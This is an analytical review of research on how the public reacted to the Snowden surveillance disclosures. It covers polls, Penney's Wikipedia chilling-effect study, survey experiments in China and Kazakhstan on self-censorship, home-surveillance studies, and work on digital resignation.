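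Political views may also explain both the knowledge and the disapproval. Republicans who agreed with the Tea Party, a movement hostile to big government, paid a great deal of attention to the story and disapproved of the programme by 65 to 29 per cent. Comparing age groups alone, however, might suggest that following the news made people more tolerant. A third of people aged 50 and over were following the phone-records story very closely, against 12 per cent of those under 30, and the oldest Americans were somewhat more likely to find the tracking acceptable.

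In July 2013, 71 per cent of people who thought the government used the data it collected only to investigate terrorism approved of the programme, compared with 43 per cent of those who suspected other uses. The suspicion may have reduced their support, but people who distrust the government are also more likely to suspect it of misusing data.

A later Pew survey asked people how the news had affected them. Of those who had heard about the programmes, 61 per cent said that following the story had made them less confident that the programmes served the public interest, and 37 per cent said more confident, according to a passage from Pew's report on the blog pbokelly (2015). This is still weak evidence that the news changed people's views, because someone who never trusted the NSA may describe that attitude as a loss of confidence. Several experiments have since used a better test, giving information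 to some people at random and withholding it from others.

### Passwords, apps and conversations

*Americans' Privacy Strategies Post-Snowden* (Shelton, Rainie and Madden 2015) is Pew Research Center's main study of whether people had changed their habits. It is based on a survey of 475 adults between November 26, 2014 and January 3, 2015, about eighteen months after the first disclosures. Eighty-seven per cent had heard at least something about the surveillance programmes, and 34 per cent of these, or 30 per cent of all adults, reported taking some step to hide their information from the government.

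Most of the steps people took were modest. According to figures quoted by the security expert Bruce Schneier (2015) in *Survey of Americans' Privacy Habits Post-Snowden*, 17 per cent of those aware of the programmes had changed their privacy settings on social media, 15 per cent used social media less often and 13 per cent had uninstalled apps. Fourteen per cent spoke more in person instead of communicating online or by phone, and 13 per cent had avoided using certain terms in online communications, the kind of self-censorship that worries civil liberties groups.

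A separate question asked how much people had changed their use of email, search engines, phones and other technology. Twenty-five per cent of those aware of the programmes had changed at least one of these habits "somewhat" or "a great deal", and Pew Research Center put the share who had changed one "a great deal" at 12 per cent. The most common change reported in the Los Angeles Times' *Snowden leaks lead Americans to scale back online activity, survey finds* (2015) was switching to a stronger password, which 25 per cent had done. A stronger password helps to keep thieves out of an account, but it doesn't stop the government from getting the contents from the company that runs it.

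These figures are much higher than the small rises in privacy-tool use that Preibusch measured in the summer of 2013. The two results are partly compatible, since people can talk in person or delete an app without leaving a trace in Preibusch's data. But the survey probably overstates the response. People had to remember changes made over a year and a half and judge whether the disclosures had prompted them, when thefts of customer data were also in the news. They had also agreed to answer four surveys on privacy over a year, which may have attracted people interested in the subject. The sample was also small, and 13 per cent of those aware of the programmes is only about 54 people.

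### Reading about terrorism on Wikipedia

A chilling effect occurs when people avoid lawful reading, searching or speaking because they think they are being watched. It is hard to measure because researchers must estimate what people would have read if they had not felt watched. Penney (2016), in *Chilling Effects*, tried to do this using Wikipedia's records of how often people open each article.

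To find articles that a nervous reader might avoid, Penney started with a list of keywords that analysts at the US Department of Homeland Security use to monitor social media. The list was a convenient source of topics, and he did not assume that the public knew of it. He used the terms in its terrorism category to find 48 English-language articles, including "Dirty bomb", "Suicide attack" and "Al-Qaeda", but also "Nigeria", "Pirates" and "Nationalism". Together they had 81 million views between January 2012 and August 2014.

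To check that the topics were sensitive, Penney paid 415 internet users to rate each one from 1 to 5. Their average rating was 2.62 for how likely they would be to avoid a topic if they knew the government was monitoring people online. He considered this noteworthy because ratings on his other three questions averaged about 2. It is still below the scale's midpoint of 3, so the typical rater did not expect to avoid the typical topic. The average ratings for individual topics ranged from 2.07 for Nigeria to 3.46 for improvised explosive devices.

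Penney then used an interrupted time series, a method that fits one straight line to the months before an event and another to the months after it. The equation is

**Yₜ = β₀ + β₁ × time + β₂ × intervention + β₃ × postslope + εₜ**

*Yₜ* is total views in month *t*. *β₀* is the starting level and *β₁* is the monthly growth before June 2013. The intervention variable is 0 before the disclosures and 1 afterwards, so *β₂* measures any sudden jump or drop. The postslope variable counts the months since the disclosures, so *β₃* measures how much the monthly growth changed. *εₜ* is the variation the lines don't explain. *β₂* should be negative if the disclosures frightened readers away, and *β₃* should also be negative if the effect kept growing.

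### Where 20 and 30 per cent come from

Press reports of the study give the decline as either 20 or 30 per cent. Penney calculated it in several ways, and an earlier draft seems to have added to the confusion.

| Figure | What it measures |
|---|---|
| 19.5% | The fall in average monthly views between the months before June 2013 and the months after |
| Over 30% | The sudden drop that the equation estimates for all 48 articles |
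| Just under 25% | The same sudden drop without the article on Hamas |
| 20% | The drop without Hamas, as Techdirt quoted it in 2016 |

The first figure compares average monthly views before the disclosures (2.78 million) with those after (2.25 million), though these averages actually give a fall of 19.0 per cent. The second is larger because readership had been growing. The earlier average includes the low months of early 2012, whereas the equation compares readership just after the disclosures with the higher level it had reached by then. The equation estimates a sudden loss of 995,085 views, compared with a total of 2.96 million in May 2013.

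Penney removed the Hamas article because two wars had distorted its figures. It had about 72,000 views in a normal month, but 928,533 in November 2012 and 1.22 million in July 2014, when Israel and Hamas were fighting. Without the Hamas article, the sudden drop is 693,617 views. The passage in Techdirt's *The Chilling Effect Of Mass Surveillance Quantified* is nearly identical to the one in Penney's published paper, but Techdirt gives this drop as 20 per cent and the published paper gives it as 25. Penney posted the paper online in April 2016 and revised it that September, so Techdirt was probably quoting the earlier version.

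Removing the Hamas article also changes the conclusion about how long the effect lasted. With all 48 articles, the change in monthly growth is not statistically significant. With 47, growth of 41,421 views a month turns into a decline of 26,092. Penney's evidence for a lasting chill therefore depends on leaving out one article. Leaving it out is reasonable because an extreme value in the second-to-last month can change the slope of the whole trend line, and Penney reports both results.

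### Comparison with other articles

Readership of Wikipedia as a whole also dropped in June 2013, by about 15 per cent when measured the same way. If the terrorism articles would have lost 15 per cent anyway, the disclosures could account for only about 10 points of their 25 per cent drop.

Penney next compared the 30 terrorism articles that raters found most sensitive with other groups of articles. Views of the 30 articles immediately fell by 26 per cent, and their trend changed from rising to falling. Views of 34 articles on infrastructure, such as "Bridge" and "Port authority", fell by 2 per cent, which could easily be chance. The trend did not change significantly for the infrastructure articles or for 26 of Wikipedia's most popular articles.

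The most important comparison is with articles on domestic security, such as those on the CIA and the Coast Guard, because they probably attract similar readers, but the result is less clear. The full group of 25 had no significant drop. After Penney removed two articles with extreme months, the drop was a little over 19 per cent. He says this drop was not statistically significant, but his table lists a p-value of 0.010, which would normally count as significant. The drop stops being significant only after a correction for autocorrelation, the tendency of neighbouring months to resemble each other, which can make a regression's results look more certain than they are. The corrected drops are 25 per cent for the terrorism articles and 7 per cent for the security articles.

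Penney analysed each group of articles separately and did not test the differences between them. A rough calculation from his uncorrected standard errors suggests that the sudden drops of 26 and 19 per cent are too close to tell apart. But the terrorism articles had a larger sudden drop than the infrastructure articles, and their trend worsened more than that of either other group.

His results can also be used to test whether fear drove readers away. If it did, they should have avoided the sensitive articles more than the harmless ones. Because the equation is linear, subtracting the results for the 30 sensitive articles from those for all 47 gives the results for the other 17, which include "Iraq", "Pirates" and "Nigeria". These lost about 23 per cent of their views at once, almost as much as the sensitive articles, so the sudden drop, which received most of the publicity, is poor evidence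 of a chilling effect. The later trend is better evidence because, relative to readership, growth in views worsened about three times as much for the sensitive articles as for the others.

### Other explanations

News about surveillance might have displaced curiosity about terrorism, which could explain part of the sudden drop in views but does not explain the later decline. The 48 articles accounted for only about 3 in every 10,000 views of English Wikipedia, so even a small change in what interested people could have reduced their readership noticeably. However, the extra interest in surveillance was gone by early July 2013, so any readers it had distracted should have come back that summer. With the article on Hamas included, views did rise modestly until November, but in August 2014 they were still below their level in April and May 2013.

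Interest in terrorism may also have been unusually high just before the disclosures because two bombs exploded at the Boston Marathon in April 2013. The bombing probably led people to read articles on terrorism and homemade explosives, and readership would have fallen in June as that interest faded, even without Snowden. The bombing would also have made the trend line fitted to the earlier months steeper, so the drop below it would have looked larger. The equation also doesn't adjust for the season, although students probably look up fewer countries and political movements once the school year ends.

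The Signpost's *The chilling effect of surveillance on Wikipedia readers*, a review in Wikipedia's community newspaper, praised Penney's care but pointed out that his article counts cover only desktop computers. Readers were gradually moving to phones, which removed them from the counts. His figures for Wikipedia as a whole include all devices, so they are a poor guide to how desktop readership was changing. The comparison groups are a better guide because their counts come from the same desktop-only source. Phones could explain the difference between the groups only if readers of articles about terrorism switched sooner than readers of articles about bridges.

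Alex Marthews and Catherine Tucker had already studied Google searches in a 2015 working paper, *Government Surveillance and Internet Search Behavior*. They drew on the same Homeland Security list, had people rate how sensitive the terms were, and used popular search terms as a rough comparison group. Penney reports their finding that searches for certain sensitive terms fell by 5 per cent after June 2013. Marthews and Tucker also observed a longer-run change among Google users in other countries, who might have turned to search engines based outside the United States.

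Five per cent is much smaller than 25 or 30, but the two studies measured different things. Google supplies each term's share of all searches, so a general fall in searching would not affect the result. Penney used raw counts, so the fairer comparison is with the 10 points left after he allowed for Wikipedia's overall decline. The Google measure is also imperfect, because some people may have made the same searches on another search engine, and a term's share can fall when people search more for other things.

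Some people probably did become more cautious. Both studies point in that direction, as do the answers of the minority in Pew's survey who said they avoided certain terms. The published figures do not support a precise estimate of how many people became more cautious, and the largest figures almost certainly overstate the effect.

### How long the changes lasted

Pew Research Center's *How Americans have viewed government surveillance and privacy since Snowden leaks* (2018), a review of five years of surveys, cites no result for the approval question after January 2014. Answers to other questions suggest that the unease continued. In the survey of late 2014 and early 2015, 57 per cent considered it unacceptable for the government to monitor American citizens' communications, and 52 per cent were worried about the surveillance programmes. Fewer, about four in ten, were at least somewhat concerned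 about monitoring of their own searches, emails or mobile phones. Without earlier answers to the same questions, these figures cannot show whether worry was rising or falling.

Some changes in behaviour last without continuing concern. A person who changed a privacy setting in 2013 may still have had it in 2015 without having thought about the NSA in between. Avoiding a search term takes a fresh decision each time, so the Google and Wikipedia data are more informative about lasting caution, but both series are short. Techdirt reported that the dip in Google searches ended after a few months. Penney considered its duration unknown, because the data stopped in mid-December 2013.

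Penney's data end in August 2014, and he suggests that the decline on Wikipedia may have been permanent. This is a lot to infer from a straight line fitted to about fifteen months of data. At the rate he estimates, the 47 articles would have had no readers after about seven years, so the decline must have slowed or stopped.

Traffic to the Hamas article also suggests that caution had limits. The article had more views in July 2014, a year after the disclosures, than during the fighting of November 2012. Penney suggests that people may have wanted to understand the 2014 war more than they feared being monitored, or that the war may have attracted new readers who had never been worried. Page counts cannot distinguish between these explanations because they do not record who was reading.

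## Does learning about monitoring turn people against it?

Learning that a government monitors people does not reliably turn them against the monitoring. Information seems to change opinion more when it describes how monitoring could harm someone, particularly someone like the reader, but even then the changes are often small. Reminding people of surveillance can also make them less willing to give an opinion, which makes surveys on the subject harder to interpret.

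An experiment can separate the effect of learning about surveillance from the views people already held, which the polls that followed Snowden's disclosures could not do. Researchers choose at random who receives the information, so the groups should otherwise be alike, and any difference between their answers beyond what chance would produce is an effect of the information.

### Snowden's hypothesis

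Snowden hoped that people would oppose state surveillance once they knew about it. *Testing Snowden's Hypothesis* (Valentino, Neuner and colleagues, 2020) examined whether he was right, using a nationally representative survey and two experiments to study what makes people support government surveillance of American citizens' private electronic communications and web browsing.

The researchers suspected that most citizens expect the government to use such powers against other groups rather than themselves. If so, learning more about the programmes would give most people little reason to object. Empathy for the groups at risk, which the researchers call outgroup empathy, might give them a reason to.

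*Testing Snowden's Hypothesis* found that the public knew more about government surveillance than many people presume, but those who knew more were about as likely to support it as those who knew less. Personal interests also made little difference. Empathy for outgroups strongly predicted opposition, even after the researchers controlled for many other factors. In the experiments, outgroup empathy also increased opposition, while information about actual surveillance practices did not.

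The survey result conflicts with Amy Zegart's poll, in which better-informed people supported the intelligence agencies less, though the questions were about different things. The link with empathy is only a correlation, so the experiments are better evidence. People who sympathise with minorities may also hold other views that make them wary of state power, and researchers can adjust statistically only for differences they have measured.

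They do not show that information never matters. If most people already knew the main facts, as Pew's survey of late 2014 suggests, hearing them again could not change much. The first disclosure of an unknown programme might have a larger effect.

The effect also depends on what people learn. They can judge whether a programme is acceptable partly from court approval, which raised support in Pew's 2013 experiment, but not from the mere fact that the programme exists.

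### A story about Xiao Zhang

In *Knowing Is Disturbing*, Guo and Kostka (2025) distinguish between knowing that digital monitoring exists and knowing that it is intrusive or repressive. They tested the effect of the second kind in China, where official accounts present monitoring as protection against crime and terrorism.

In June and July 2023, 4,507 people in mainland China each read one of nine versions of a short story about Xiao Zhang, a character whose daily life resembled their own. About 500 people read each version. One version mentioned no monitoring. In another, Xiao Zhang discovers that the authorities are recording his or her payments, journeys and chats. In a third, a friend in a government department explains that cameras capture everyone's face and movements in public places. Other versions described censorship, either of Xiao Zhang's own posts or of websites and accounts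 in general, and some combined surveillance with censorship.

Participants then rated their understanding, acceptance, satisfaction and support from 1 to 5, both for Xiao Zhang's situation and for the government's digital practices in real life. The table gives the effect of each kind of monitoring on its own, compared with the story that mentioned none. The size of the statistical errors suggests that the researchers added the four ratings together, which would give a scale from 4 to 20.

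| What the story described | Change in attitude to Xiao Zhang's situation | Change in attitude to real government practices |
|---|---|---|
| Surveillance of Xiao Zhang personally | −0.72 | −0.41 |
| Surveillance of everyone | −0.32 (borderline) | −0.17 (not significant) |
| Censorship of Xiao Zhang's own posts | −0.40 | −0.07 (not significant) |
| Censorship of websites and accounts generally | −0.38 | −0.19 (not significant) |

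Even the largest change is less than a fifth of a point on each five-point question. Guo and Kostka conclude that the stories significantly changed attitudes only to the hypothetical situation, but their figures include an exception. People who read that the authorities were monitoring Xiao Zhang personally also viewed real government practices less favorably, and the difference is statistically significant.

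The stories also affected how people said they would feel in Xiao Zhang's place. Positive feelings, such as happiness and security, fell in all eight versions that mentioned monitoring or censorship. Negative feelings rose significantly in only three, all of which involved personal surveillance. Guo and Kostka estimate that the loss of positive feeling accounts for 40 to 80 per cent of the change in attitudes, and the increase in negative feeling for only 3 to 10 per cent. These estimates are less certain than the effects of the stories, because the researchers could randomly assign the stories but not the feelings. People may say surveillance would make them unhappy because they disapprove of it.

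That spring Guo and Kostka had also conducted 50 interviews with 64 people in ten Chinese cities. Many barely noticed cameras in public places or did not mind them, and one said that "only criminals will mind". Interviewees reacted much more strongly to personal surveillance. One was disgusted that the messaging app WeChat was monitoring private conversations, and another was shocked to learn that someone had monitored a private group.

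These findings may be compatible with the American study, in which personal interests hardly mattered. If few Americans could imagine the government targeting them, a survey would find little connection between personal risk and opposition. The story about Xiao Zhang made that risk easy to imagine. Both studies suggest that people object more when they can picture surveillance harming them or people they care about. Guo and Kostka also cite an experiment in four European democracies in which support for extensive surveillance was higher when the targets were potential criminals.

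The average effect across China may be smaller than the table suggests. The sample overrepresented well-educated city dwellers, and Guo and Kostka found the strongest reactions among better-educated people, those who followed foreign news, and those between their late twenties and mid-thirties.

### Social credit and the misuse of data

China's social credit systems record how people and businesses behave and can reward or penalise them for it. Guo and Kostka report that, in a survey experiment in three Chinese regions, telling people about the systems' repressive potential significantly reduced their support for them (Xu, Kostka and Cao, 2022). In a later experiment by Xu and colleagues (2023), support fell when participants saw how Western media portrayed the systems and learned that the systems monitored their social behaviour.

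Many participants had probably heard of social credit before. The new information was about what the state could do with it. This may explain why information had an effect here but not in the experiments by Valentino and colleagues.

A 2024 study by Karpa and Rochlitz, which Guo and Kostka also summarise, found similar effects in Russia, Turkey, Germany and the United States, where people supported digital government tools less after learning how the government might misuse them. Information about misuse can therefore reduce support in a democracy too, so China's political system may not explain the contrast, even though censorship and propaganda leave more for a researcher to reveal there. However, objecting to a government app is not the same as objecting to the NSA.

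In public debate, people also hear arguments for surveillance, as they did when the Obama administration defended the NSA's programmes in 2013. An experiment that describes only the dangers may therefore overstate how much the same facts would change opinion in such a debate.

### Reminders that make people quieter

People who dislike surveillance may also be afraid to say so. In *Digital Surveillance and Self-Censorship in Autocracies*, Karpa (2026) studied this fear in an online experiment with 5,025 people in Kazakhstan in November 2023. The participants had reason to be cautious. In 2019 the government had briefly made people install a digital certificate that could decrypt traffic passing through the country's largest internet provider. In January 2022 the authorities met mass protests with force, and the unrest left hundreds dead and thousands under arrest.

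One group in Karpa's experiment read standard instructions. A second also read that the government might be able to access information about their online activity, and a third read that encryption would keep their answers confidential. Everyone then said whether four things were generally justified, or chose "prefer not to answer". Three of the questions were politically sensitive. The fourth, about working more than 50 hours a week, was included to check whether the warning about government access made people skip questions even when they weren't sensitive.

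| Question | Declined to answer, no reminder | Declined to answer, surveillance reminder |
|---|---|---|
| Taking part in protests for political change | 28.6% | 32.6% |
| Helping Russia avoid Western sanctions | 31.7% | 34.2% |
| Russia's invasion of Ukraine | 31.6% | 34.8% |

The reminder increased refusals to answer the sensitive questions by an average of 3.3 percentage points but had no effect on refusals to answer the question about working hours. The effect was clearest for the protest question. On their own, the results for the sanctions question could be due to chance, and those for the invasion question were borderline.

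The average is based on 15,075 answers, three from each person. Someone who refuses one sensitive question will probably refuse others, so these answers contain less information than the same number from different people would, and Karpa does not mention adjusting for this. In the worst case, where each person's three answers counted as only one, the margin of error would be about 1.7 times as large, and the average effect would still be barely statistically significant.

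The reminder raised refusals by 6.1 points among the third of participants who followed foreign news, but by only 0.9 points among everyone else. Karpa suggests that people who follow foreign news know better which subjects are dangerous. But without a reminder, they were more willing than others to answer. The people who followed only domestic news may have included many who were already keeping quiet, leaving fewer for the reminder to deter. University education made no clear difference to the reminder's effect, so the larger effect "among the informed" depends on measuring how informed people are by the news they follow.

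The promise of encryption had no detectable effect. Karpa suggests that people may react more strongly to losing privacy than to gaining it, or that the promise was a weaker message than the warning. Some participants may not have believed the promise.

In the United States, Elizabeth Stoycheff of Wayne State University published an experiment in 2016 on whether reminders of surveillance discourage people from speaking out. According to Reason (2016), different groups saw different messages about government surveillance before reading a fictional Facebook post about American airstrikes on the Islamic State. Participants then said how willing they would be to express an opinion on the airstrikes, how they might respond to the post, and what they thought other Americans believed. The reminder of surveillance made people less willing to speak out if they felt their opinion was in the minority.

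Stoycheff based the study on the spiral of silence, a theory that people who think they are in the minority keep quiet because they fear isolation. Their opinion then seems rarer than it is, which discourages others who share it from speaking. A reminder that the government may be watching adds another reason to keep quiet.

Stoycheff's sample was small for such a complicated effect. Reason gives its size as 255, while Social Science Space (2016) gives 224. If 250 people were split into two equal groups and asked a yes-or-no question, the groups could easily differ by up to 12 points by chance. Karpa's average effect was about 3 points. Stoycheff's result also depends on only part of the sample, the people who felt outnumbered, and on what they said they would do about an invented post.

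There is better evidence that feeling outnumbered matters. *Dataveillance inhibits legitimate communication* (Festic, Büchi and colleagues, 2026) summarises a Pew survey of 1,801 American adults about the Snowden disclosures. People were more willing to discuss the subject in person than on social media, and less willing to discuss it anywhere if they thought they held the minority view. But the survey did not randomly remind some people of surveillance, so it cannot show whether surveillance made people more reluctant to talk.

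### When silence looks like acceptance

If monitoring makes its opponents wary of telling pollsters what they think, a poll may count some of them as undecided or even as supporters.

Karpa's results on the invasion of Ukraine show how this could happen. Among participants who gave an opinion, 37 per cent called the invasion justified without a reminder and 40 per cent did with one. Among all participants, the share who called it justified was only 0.9 points higher with the reminder, while the share who called it unjustified was 4.2 points lower. Some of this difference may be chance, but a pollster who left out those who refused to answer would have reported more support for the invasion even if nobody had changed their mind.

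People can also give false answers. Suppose that a share *D* of the public opposes surveillance and that a share *h* of these opponents pretend not to. The poll then records opposition of

**O = D(1 − h)**

A disclosure could turn people against surveillance without changing the polls if it also frightened more opponents into hiding their opinion. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that real opposition rises from 40 to 45 per cent while the share of opponents who hide their opinion rises from 10 to 20 per cent. A poll would record 36 per cent opposition both before and after the disclosure.

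This could have happened in Guo and Kostka's experiment, where participants answered questions about real government policy in a country that punishes dissent. On average, their attitudes to real practices were 4.9 per cent more positive than their attitudes to Xiao Zhang's situation. Guo and Kostka interpret the gap as a sign of moderate self-censorship, but also suggest that people may have been rationalising policies they had to live with. Participants may also have sincerely believed that the state treated them better than it treated Xiao Zhang.

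Guo and Kostka also argue that self-censorship probably made the effects of their stories look smaller than they were. Self-censorship would reduce the measured differences only slightly if people in every group were equally guarded. It would reduce them much more if the stories themselves made people guarded, which is plausible because Karpa found that even a brief reminder had that effect.

A list experiment can reduce the problem. Researchers give one group a list of harmless statements and a second group the same list with one sensitive statement added. Participants say how many statements they agree with, but not which ones. If the first group agrees with an average of 2.1 statements and the second with 2.6, about half of the second group must agree with the sensitive statement. According to Guo and Kostka, studies using indirect methods like this have found that direct questions overstate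 support for or trust in authoritarian governments by 4 to 28 per cent.

People can therefore approve of surveillance and still fear it. Karpa cites the World Values Survey, in which 60.6 per cent of people in China and 31.6 per cent in Kazakhstan said the government should have the right to monitor emails and other online communications. Yet studies have found a great deal of self-censorship in China. Karpa suggests that some people may approve of surveillance as a way of coping with it. Others may only say they approve, which would make the 60.6 per cent figure too high.

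Being overheard by someone other than the government may also affect what people say about surveillance. The master's thesis *A Multilevel Analysis* (Goldstein-Greenwood, 2021) used World Values Survey data from 47 countries to compare private interviews with those that someone else could overhear. It found tentative evidence that people expressed less opposition to surveillance when another person was listening. But people were not randomly assigned to private interviews, and those interviewed in crowded homes may differ from others in ways that the analysis missed.

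Self-censorship is unlikely to explain the main changes in American attention and opinion after June 2013. Some people may have avoided reading about surveillance online, and Penney's Wikipedia study was designed to test for such avoidance of related topics. But a few cautious people could not explain why nearly all the extra visits to pages about surveillance disappeared within five weeks. Growing fear also could not have produced the rise in disapproval between July 2013 and January 2014, because frightened opponents would have hidden their disapproval. Fear could, however, have made the rise look smaller than it was. An error of a few points would also have mattered in June 2013, when approval and disapproval were almost equal.

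### Democracies and autocracies

No experiment described here gave people in a democracy and an autocracy the same reminder and compared how many fell silent. The 3.3-point result from Kazakhstan is therefore not directly comparable with Stoycheff's result, which measured willingness to comment on a Facebook post.

Some evidence suggests that people keep quiet for different reasons. In the American studies, it mattered whether people thought others agreed with them. Festic and colleagues also summarise a survey of 484 Turkish users of X, formerly Twitter, in which people who perceived more surveillance were less willing to speak out, whatever they thought the majority believed. Perhaps the Americans were more worried about other people's reactions and the Turkish users about the state's. This is tentative because the surveys used different questions and samples, and the Turkish one does not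 show that perceived surveillance caused the silence.

Governments also differ in whether they want people to know about monitoring. The NSA kept its phone-records programme secret, and disclosure put the Obama administration under pressure to reform it. Karpa notes that autocrats may advertise their surveillance powers so that people discipline themselves. A newspaper report about such powers could then lower readers' opinion of the government while making them less likely to criticise it openly. A fall in open criticism after the report would therefore be poor evidence that readers approved.

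### One reminder or many

In most of these experiments, people received one message and answered questions soon afterwards, so the experiments would miss a change that took months, like the fall in approval of the NSA's data collection after July 2013. Guo and Kostka acknowledge that their experiment cannot show whether the effects last. Karpa suggests that the results from Kazakhstan support a theory that silence builds up over time, but an experiment with a single reminder cannot test whether it does.

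In Switzerland, Festic and colleagues studied repeated exposure to news about data tracking. For six weeks in September and October 2023, 827 internet users received a notification and a short news article every three days, 19 times in all. Each time, participants had a 70 per cent chance of receiving a version that mentioned the tracking of people's data by companies or the state. One article, for example, described new abortion bans in American states, and its tracking version described women deleting period-tracking apps because they feared someone could use the data against them. Participants believed the study was about online news.

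Because almost everyone saw both kinds of article, the researchers could compare each person's answers on different days. After reading an article about tracking, people were slightly less comfortable sharing an opinion online (0.17 points lower on a five-point scale). The odds that they were comfortable searching for information on the topic were 13 per cent lower, and the odds that they would answer a personal question were 23 per cent lower. The search result is especially useful because participants who said they were comfortable had to do the search and paste in a link.

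The articles had little effect on how closely people felt watched. On a five-point scale, the average was 3.77 after an article about tracking and 3.69 after another article. Festic and colleagues point out that people in a digital society are already constantly monitored, so the experiment measured only the effect of an additional reminder. Readers of the article about period-tracking apps also learned that other people had become more cautious, and may have followed their example.

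The evidence that the effect accumulated was weak. On average, people who happened to receive more articles about tracking were less comfortable searching for information, but their willingness to share opinions or personal details did not clearly differ. This was not a strong test, because everyone had the same 70 per cent chance of receiving an article about tracking each time. Most people received between 11 and 15, so exposure varied little.

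Comfort with sharing opinions also rose by about 0.23 points over the study, more than the 0.17 points by which an article about tracking lowered it. Participants may have grown used to the questions or come to trust the researchers. Without a group that saw no articles about tracking, we can't tell how much the articles affected this trend. The average effect also doesn't show whether people were getting used to the reminders, which would require comparing their reactions to the first few articles about tracking with their reactions to the last few.

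## Why does concern fade while monitoring continues?

Concern fades less than attention does. Americans mostly stopped looking up surveillance within five weeks of Snowden's first disclosure, but their disapproval and worry lasted much longer. An explanation therefore has to cover both why worry sometimes declines and why people who are still worried do so little about it.

People may get used to being watched. They may still dislike it but decide that resistance is useless. They may relax because the harm they feared never happens. Or their opinion may depend less on the monitoring than on other circumstances, such as a recent terrorist attack or which party controls the agency.

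People's behaviour is a poor guide to why their concern has faded. Someone who is used to cameras, someone who has given up and someone who feels reassured will all walk past one without reacting. But they would probably describe their feelings differently, and different events would revive their objections.

| Explanation | What surveys should find | What should revive the reaction |
|---|---|---|
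| Habituation | Worry falls as exposure continues | A new or different kind of monitoring |
| Resignation | Worry stays high, but people feel powerless | A realistic way to resist |
| The feared harm does not arrive | Worry falls as people gain experience | A harm that people can see |
| Fear of attack | Worry about monitoring falls after an attack, then recovers | Time without another attack |
| Party and trust | Worry falls in one party and rises in the other | A change of government |

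The best evidence would come from following the same people for years and asking them repeatedly how much surveillance worried them and whether they thought they could do anything about it. Few researchers have tried this, partly because few people would agree to intrusive monitoring for an experiment.

### Cameras in Finnish homes

Twelve people in Finland agreed to be monitored at home for the Helsinki Privacy Experiment, reported in *Long-term Effects of Ubiquitous Surveillance in the Home* (Oulasvirta, Pihlajamaa and colleagues, 2012). The researchers put video cameras with microphones into the participants' ten households and logged their use of computers, smartphones, wireless networks, televisions, DVDs and customer cards. The participants filled in a questionnaire every month and gave interviews after six and twelve months.

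Participants' privacy concerns levelled off after about three months, according to the researchers' announcement, *Study exposes the negative effects of increasing computerized surveillance* (2012). CNN reports that all twelve participants were worried at first and that ten of them said they had got used to the lack of privacy. Even those who were most critical at the start eventually adjusted.

Much of the discomfort remained. Surveillance caused annoyance, concern, anxiety or anger in all but one participant, although a standard scale showed no effects as severe as depression or alcoholism. Participants particularly disliked the cameras recording them naked or having sex. To the researchers' surprise, participants found computer logging just as disturbing, partly because it took away the anonymity of their conversations. One household's discomfort grew with longer exposure, and they left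 the study after six months because the loss of privacy had become unbearable.

The others may not have become habituated in the strict sense either. All but one of the participants changed their behaviour to control what the system could record. Some gave up a favourite activity or hid it from the sensors, and some went to internet cafés to search the web. The researchers attribute the levelling-off to these precautions. A person who stops undressing in front of a camera has less to worry about, even if she would mind being filmed undressed as much as on the first day. Antti Oulasvirta, who led the study, added that the new routines made home life fragile, because an unexpected social event could disrupt them.

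People can rarely take such precautions against government surveillance. The Finnish participants knew where the cameras were and could move out of view, but a Verizon customer in 2013 could not make a phone call without adding to the records that the NSA collected. If worry levelled off in Helsinki because people regained some control, it may not level off among people who have no control.

Habituation also requires a repeated stimulus, and people covered by the phone-records programme never experienced one. They could have grown tired of news about the programme, but that is not the same as accepting it. Habituation better explains how people come to ignore street cameras, which many of Guo and Kostka's interviewees in China barely noticed.

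Twelve volunteers are too few to show how common the Finnish reaction would be. Even if the researchers had chosen them at random, a result of ten out of twelve would be compatible with a true share anywhere from about 52 to 98 per cent. In fact, the volunteers had answered an internet advertisement, most were in their twenties, and half were students. People who could not bear a camera in their home were unlikely to apply, so the study probably overstates how easily people adjust. Participants could also leave whenever they liked, as one household did. But cameras in the home are more intrusive than most government monitoring, and people might get used to milder monitoring sooner.

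Noy and Cases (2025) found a different pattern in a French study of four pairs of students who lived for a year at a time in a flat with more than 70 sensors. The students took steps to protect their data at first but later stopped, which Noy and Cases attribute to habituation. They argue that this could explain why researchers disagree about the "privacy paradox", the apparent gap between how much people say they value privacy and how little they protect it. The same residents would show the paradox months after moving in but not when they first arrived.

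The French study had only eight students, so its result is tentative. The students dropped their precautions, whereas people in Helsinki kept theirs even as they became calmer. People would also drop precautions if they had decided these were pointless, so only the students' own accounts can show whether they no longer minded being monitored or had given up trying to protect themselves.

### Digital resignation

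In their 2019 article *The corporate cultivation of digital resignation*, Draper and Turow use "digital resignation" to mean the condition of people who want to control the information companies have about them but feel unable to. They consider it a rational response to a situation individuals cannot change, and argue that routine corporate practices encourage this helplessness. In an interview with the University of Sydney, Draper added that powerlessness may discourage people from acting together as well as individually.

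The idea came from a telephone survey of 1,506 American internet users in February and March 2015. In *The Tradeoff Fallacy*, Turow, Hennessy and Draper used it to test the marketing industry's claim that people willingly exchange their data for discounts and better service. They counted respondents as resigned only if they agreed with two statements, one that they wanted control over what marketers could learn about them and one that they had little of it. Interviewers hid the connection between the two statements by mixing them in random order with four others.

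Turow, Lelkes and colleagues (2023), in *Americans Cannot Consent to Companies' Use of Their Data*, repeated the exercise with 2,014 adults in 2022. Both surveys also asked people to imagine their usual supermarket offered discounts in return for collecting information about all their purchases.

| | 2015 | 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Want control over what marketers can learn | 84% | 91% |
| Have come to accept (2015) or believe (2022) that they have little control | 65% | 79% |
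| Agree with both statements, and so count as resigned | 58% | 74% |
| Would accept the supermarket's offer | 43% | 47% |
| Resigned, among those who would accept | 57% | 81% |

The surveys distinguish shoppers who think it is fair to exchange their data for a discount from those who hand over their data but don't think the exchange is fair. A marketer who saw 43 per cent of customers hand over their data could not tell how many were in each group. In the 2015 survey, only 4 per cent of people agreed with all three statements describing such exchanges as fair or acceptable, and even a more generous measure put the figure at only 21 per cent. Ninety-one per cent rejected the idea that a discount made it fair for companies to collect information without their knowledge.

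Acceptance of the supermarket's offer also fell when interviewers described what the store might work out from the data. It dropped to 33 per cent if the store would infer whether the customer bought low-fat food, to 21 per cent for the family's health, and to 19 per cent for the customer's race. As in the experiments on government monitoring, people objected more once they could picture a specific use.

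It is harder to show that resignation causes people to give up their data. Turow, Hennessy and Draper emphasise that 57 per cent of those who took the deal in 2015 were resigned, but so were 58 per cent of the whole sample. These figures imply that about 42 per cent of resigned people accepted the offer, compared with 44 per cent of everyone else. The researchers also found no correlation between resignation and accepting discounts (−0.01), whereas belief in fair exchange was a good predictor (0.56).

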